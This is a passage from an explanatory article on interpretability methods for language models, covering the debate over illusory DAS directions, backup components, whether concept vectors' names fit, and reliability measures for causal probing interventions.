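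Disconnected directions certainly exist in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In the small version of GPT-2, such a layer computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce 768. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and they are the same for every input. This is the exact, shared null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof requires.

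Makelov and colleagues used DAS on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after saying that John gave something to. GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". In an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to this task, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and supported it with further experiments on how the model computes the answer. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

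In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that a good description of a representation may include such directions. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Exchanges in the MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly, so they interpret the result as a failure to find any relevant structure.

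Makelov and colleagues' test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues proposed, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third hidden value carries x to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the obvious direction. Exchanging along it can change the output from 1 to 5. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction.

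This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If it is rescaled to length 1, it changes the output to 5. But because the output is a single number, the rescaled remainder of any direction that affects it does the same, including the remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues regard as illusory. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the right one keeps 20%. Neither version of the test can identify the right direction in this example.

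The two teams agree on the algebra but dispute whether a dormant direction is a real part of the model's computation. A direction can look dormant because two pathways normally cancel each other, and Wu and colleagues would consider finding such pathways informative. Makelov and colleagues think cancelling pathways are possible but unlikely to exist in as many layers as the illusion could affect. In either case, exchanging values produces a combination that may never occur in ordinary use.

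This matters for Emneby and colleagues' birth-year direction, which they also found with DAS. A dormant component has no covariance with the birth year, so a ridge probe would give it almost no weight. If the DAS direction were an even mixture of disconnected and dormant parts, its cosine with the ridge direction would be at most 0.71. The observed cosine was about 0.9, which rules out an even mixture but not a smaller dormant part.

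### Backup components

Removing a direction can also fail to change the output even though the model normally uses it. Suppose one component adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 3. Removing the first component leaves the logit at 3 because the second now adds the 3 instead. If researchers hold the second component at its ordinary value of 0 during the removal, the logit falls to 0, which reveals the first component's contribution.

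Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found backup components in language models. These become active only when another component is missing. Joshi and colleagues point out that whether a component is necessary depends on what the experiment holds fixed. They recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting the component removes it.

The null result for phrase boundaries in BERT withstands this objection better than the one for capitulation in Llama-3.1-8B. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-boundary information from BERT's final activations, so no later layer could have restored it, though a nonlinear trace might have remained. Aamir and Bin Adil removed only one direction from each layer of Llama, so other directions could have carried the same information.

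### Whether the name fits

If an intervention passes all these tests, the direction influences the output, but its name could still be wrong. For example, a vector that makes the right answer more likely may partly be favouring the letter A.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) tested names in mathematics, where definitions specify exactly how concepts are related. Gangloff computed a vector for each of 201 concepts by averaging the activations at the end of texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. The steering experiments used the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

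A text's score on a concept's vector can move as intended without a matching change in what the text is about. Steering towards a more general concept than the text's own raised its score on the general concept's vector only within a narrow range of strengths, which in the larger model was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. Even within that range, the text changed little. Steering raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model acting as judge detected no difference. The judge did detect the difference made by inserting one sentence about the general concept, which raised the score by 0.15 standard deviations.

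The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one that makes the model write about it. Gangloff also computed a "writing vector" for each concept, which is the direction that most raises the logit of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts with one-token names, the cosine between the writing vector and the concept vector was between −0.08 and 0.11. For emotions, the average cosine was also low, at 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. Yet adding an emotion's concept vector typically made its name one of the 60 tokens whose probability rose most, while the names of technical mathematical concepts typically ranked in the thousands.

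Gangloff then checked whether the vectors reflect definitions. Every group is a monoid, for example, but not every monoid is a group, so texts about groups should score higher on "monoid" than texts about monoids score on "group". At layer 16 of four models, this held for 54% to 57% of such pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. The scores reflected how closely two concepts are related, but so did statistics of the words in the texts. After Gangloff removed what word statistics explained, the scores no longer reflected closeness.

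The models represented more than the vectors captured. A probe trained on statements about other structures distinguished true statements from near misses, such as calling a non-commutative group abelian, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. A vector named "group" may therefore represent the topic of group theory while the model represents membership in the concept elsewhere. Steering could not have revealed this, because a topic vector could also make the model write about groups. The steering tests used only 12 pairs of concepts. The vectors came from generated texts read at the last token, and other ways of computing them may do better. Vectors computed from questions about particular objects captured membership much better.

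Testing whether an intervention changes other properties helps show whether the direction's name fits. When Jung and colleagues added the "social" direction at strength 32, events that change a character's thoughts or feelings fell by 16 points, and events that change the physical world fell by 24 points. An event could have several labels, so a rise in social events did not force the others to fall. The direction may represent something broader than social events, or adding it so strongly may have had side effects.

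Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures for this. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the intended property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64, less than one with 0.7 on both. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that this trade-off arises because a more powerful intervention can change the target more completely but may also do more collateral damage.

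*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates selectivity by comparing a probe's probabilities for another property before and after the intervention. It divides the change by the largest possible change and subtracts the result from 1. If the probabilities go from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. One method in the paper reached perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

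These scores come from probes, so the measures have the same weaknesses as the probes. An intervention could reach perfect completeness by changing a property that is correlated with the concept and that the probe also detects. Selectivity covers only the properties that researchers measure.

### Controls for each gap

| Open question | Control | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Would other pushes do the same? | At least 19 random vectors, in both signs, with the same tuning and the same effect on neutral text | What the direction represents |
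| Would other vectors work as well? | Vectors from several recipes and prompts, compared on full output probabilities and many behaviours | Whether an untested vector works too |
| Did the exchange activate a dormant pathway? | Exchanging the whole activation, and the parts of the direction separately | Whether pathways that cancel are part of the model's computation |
| Did a backup hide the effect? | Holding later components fixed, and removing several copies together | Whether unknown copies remain |
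| Does the name fit? | Examples that separate the concept from its companions, and measurements of other properties in the output | Whether an unmeasured companion explains the effect |

Joshi and colleagues add that a direction should keep its effect on new kinds of data, and that interventions on it should combine predictably with interventions on other parts of the model. For example, an honesty direction should still work on statements from a new domain, and adding it together with a politeness direction should make the answers both more honest and more polite.
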